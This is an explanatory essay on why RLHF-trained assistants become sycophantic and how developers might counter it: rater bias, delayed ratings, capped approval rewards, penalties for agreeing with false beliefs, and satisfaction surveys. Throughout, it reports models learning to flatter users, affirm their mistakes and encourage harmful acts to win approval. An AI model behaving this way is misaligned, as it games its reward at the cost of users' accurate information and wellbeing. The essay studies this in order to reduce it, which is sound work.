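Sharma's experiment shows that raters also reward agreement, so a company can't eliminate sycophancy just by ignoring user feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a change in the rater's state can bias judgements in a way that the reward model learns and training amplifies.

But raters have two advantages. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so, as Williams and colleagues note, it can't learn to exploit one rater's particular weaknesses, only those that most raters share. Third-party raters also judge answers to other people's questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because an answer that repeats the user's mistake then matches what the judge believes. If they are right, training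 on thumbs ratings or Arena votes should produce more sycophantic models than training on third-party ratings. So should training on Bai's comparisons, because those crowdworkers wrote their own prompts.

A company can also give raters time, sources and instructions to check facts, but it can't ask users to do the same. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the problem is the structure of the signal. This is true of collecting more of the same judgements, since more data doesn't reduce a bias they all share. The argument goes too far if it means comparisons can never work, because a rater who looks up whether irons melt polyester gives a better comparison in the same format.

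### Whose taste should decide?

Without user feedback, the company has to rely on its own taste to decide what a good answer is. In April 2025 the testers' taste was a better guide than the users' ratings, but that is one case, and a small group of staff can't know what suits hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default can suit everyone. It responded by promising a choice of personalities and exploring ways for the public to influence the default.

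Letting users choose their assistant's style respects them, but they may still choose one that pleases them without serving them better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. The affirming assistant was chosen by 54.6%. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% chose a different assistant, which is a reason not to impose affirmation on everyone.

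A person may reasonably want comfort after a bad day, and a company that refuses to give it is being paternalistic. That is a reason to let users' wishes shape an assistant's tone and when it offers criticism, but it doesn't justify a false statement about how hot an iron can safely be, because a user who ruins their tablecloth by relying on that statement never chose that result.

### Asking later

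Ratings can reward pleasing advice over useful advice partly because developers ask for them before users can tell whether the advice worked. A user who rates ironing advice the next day knows whether the cloth survived, so the rating reflects the result. Delayed feedback should be clearly better for repairs, recipes, code and travel bookings if enough people answer, though those who do may still be the ones with the strongest feelings.

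Delaying the rating helps less when the advice changes the person who gives it. After using the sycophantic model, Cheng's participants were more convinced that they had been right. If someone had asked them a week later whether the advice was good, many would presumably have said yes, and nobody would have asked a friend who never got an apology. In another of Williams's settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, acted, and then rated the assistant. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first, so the model learned to encourage them. A delayed rating would catch this only if the company waited until the harm appeared, which could take decades for smoking.

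### Limiting what approval can buy

A company can keep the thumbs but stop them from outweighing everything else. Take again the careful wax answer, with 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted thumbs-up, and the confident one, with 0.8 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the confident answer wins. Two simple rules reverse that:

| Rule | Careful answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add the weighted scores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
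| Count approval only up to 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Count approval only if correctness is at least 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The cap removes the extra reward for exceptionally pleasing answers, where flattery is most rewarded. The threshold means that approval only affects the choice among good answers. Both rules rely on the correctness score. If that score comes from a reward model that also rates persuasive falsehoods as correct, the confident answer may pass.

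Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a gap of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and the model still agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. To apply the penalty, developers need a program that detects agreement and a set of prompts in which they know the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would produce an assistant that argues with people who are right.

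In a simpler correction, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers, and a reply agreeing to it, to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The model then selected more truthful answers than before, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge of truth would.

### Written standards and long-term satisfaction

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out, but the standard failed because no launch test enforced it. OpenAI now has tests that help enforce it, though Williams's results suggest that a fixed set of public questions can miss behaviour aimed at a few users. Those results support inspecting answers to the kinds of prompt used in training, which only the developer can do. Outsiders can also criticise a written standard more easily than the weights in a reward.

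OpenAI first responded to the incident by promising to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would catch an assistant that delights people for a day and then irritates them, but it might not catch the kind that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. Over three weeks, their participants consistently found the affirming assistant more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it, and increasingly felt that it understood them. Any measure of satisfaction with the product would have favored the affirming assistant at the end as well as at the start.

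The disadvantage appeared only when the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. A company could ask the same question in occasional surveys of randomly chosen users and compare the answers between versions of its model. The effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so by a standard calculation the company would need roughly 400 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. ChatGPT has enough users to supply that many replies in a day if the company chose to run the survey.
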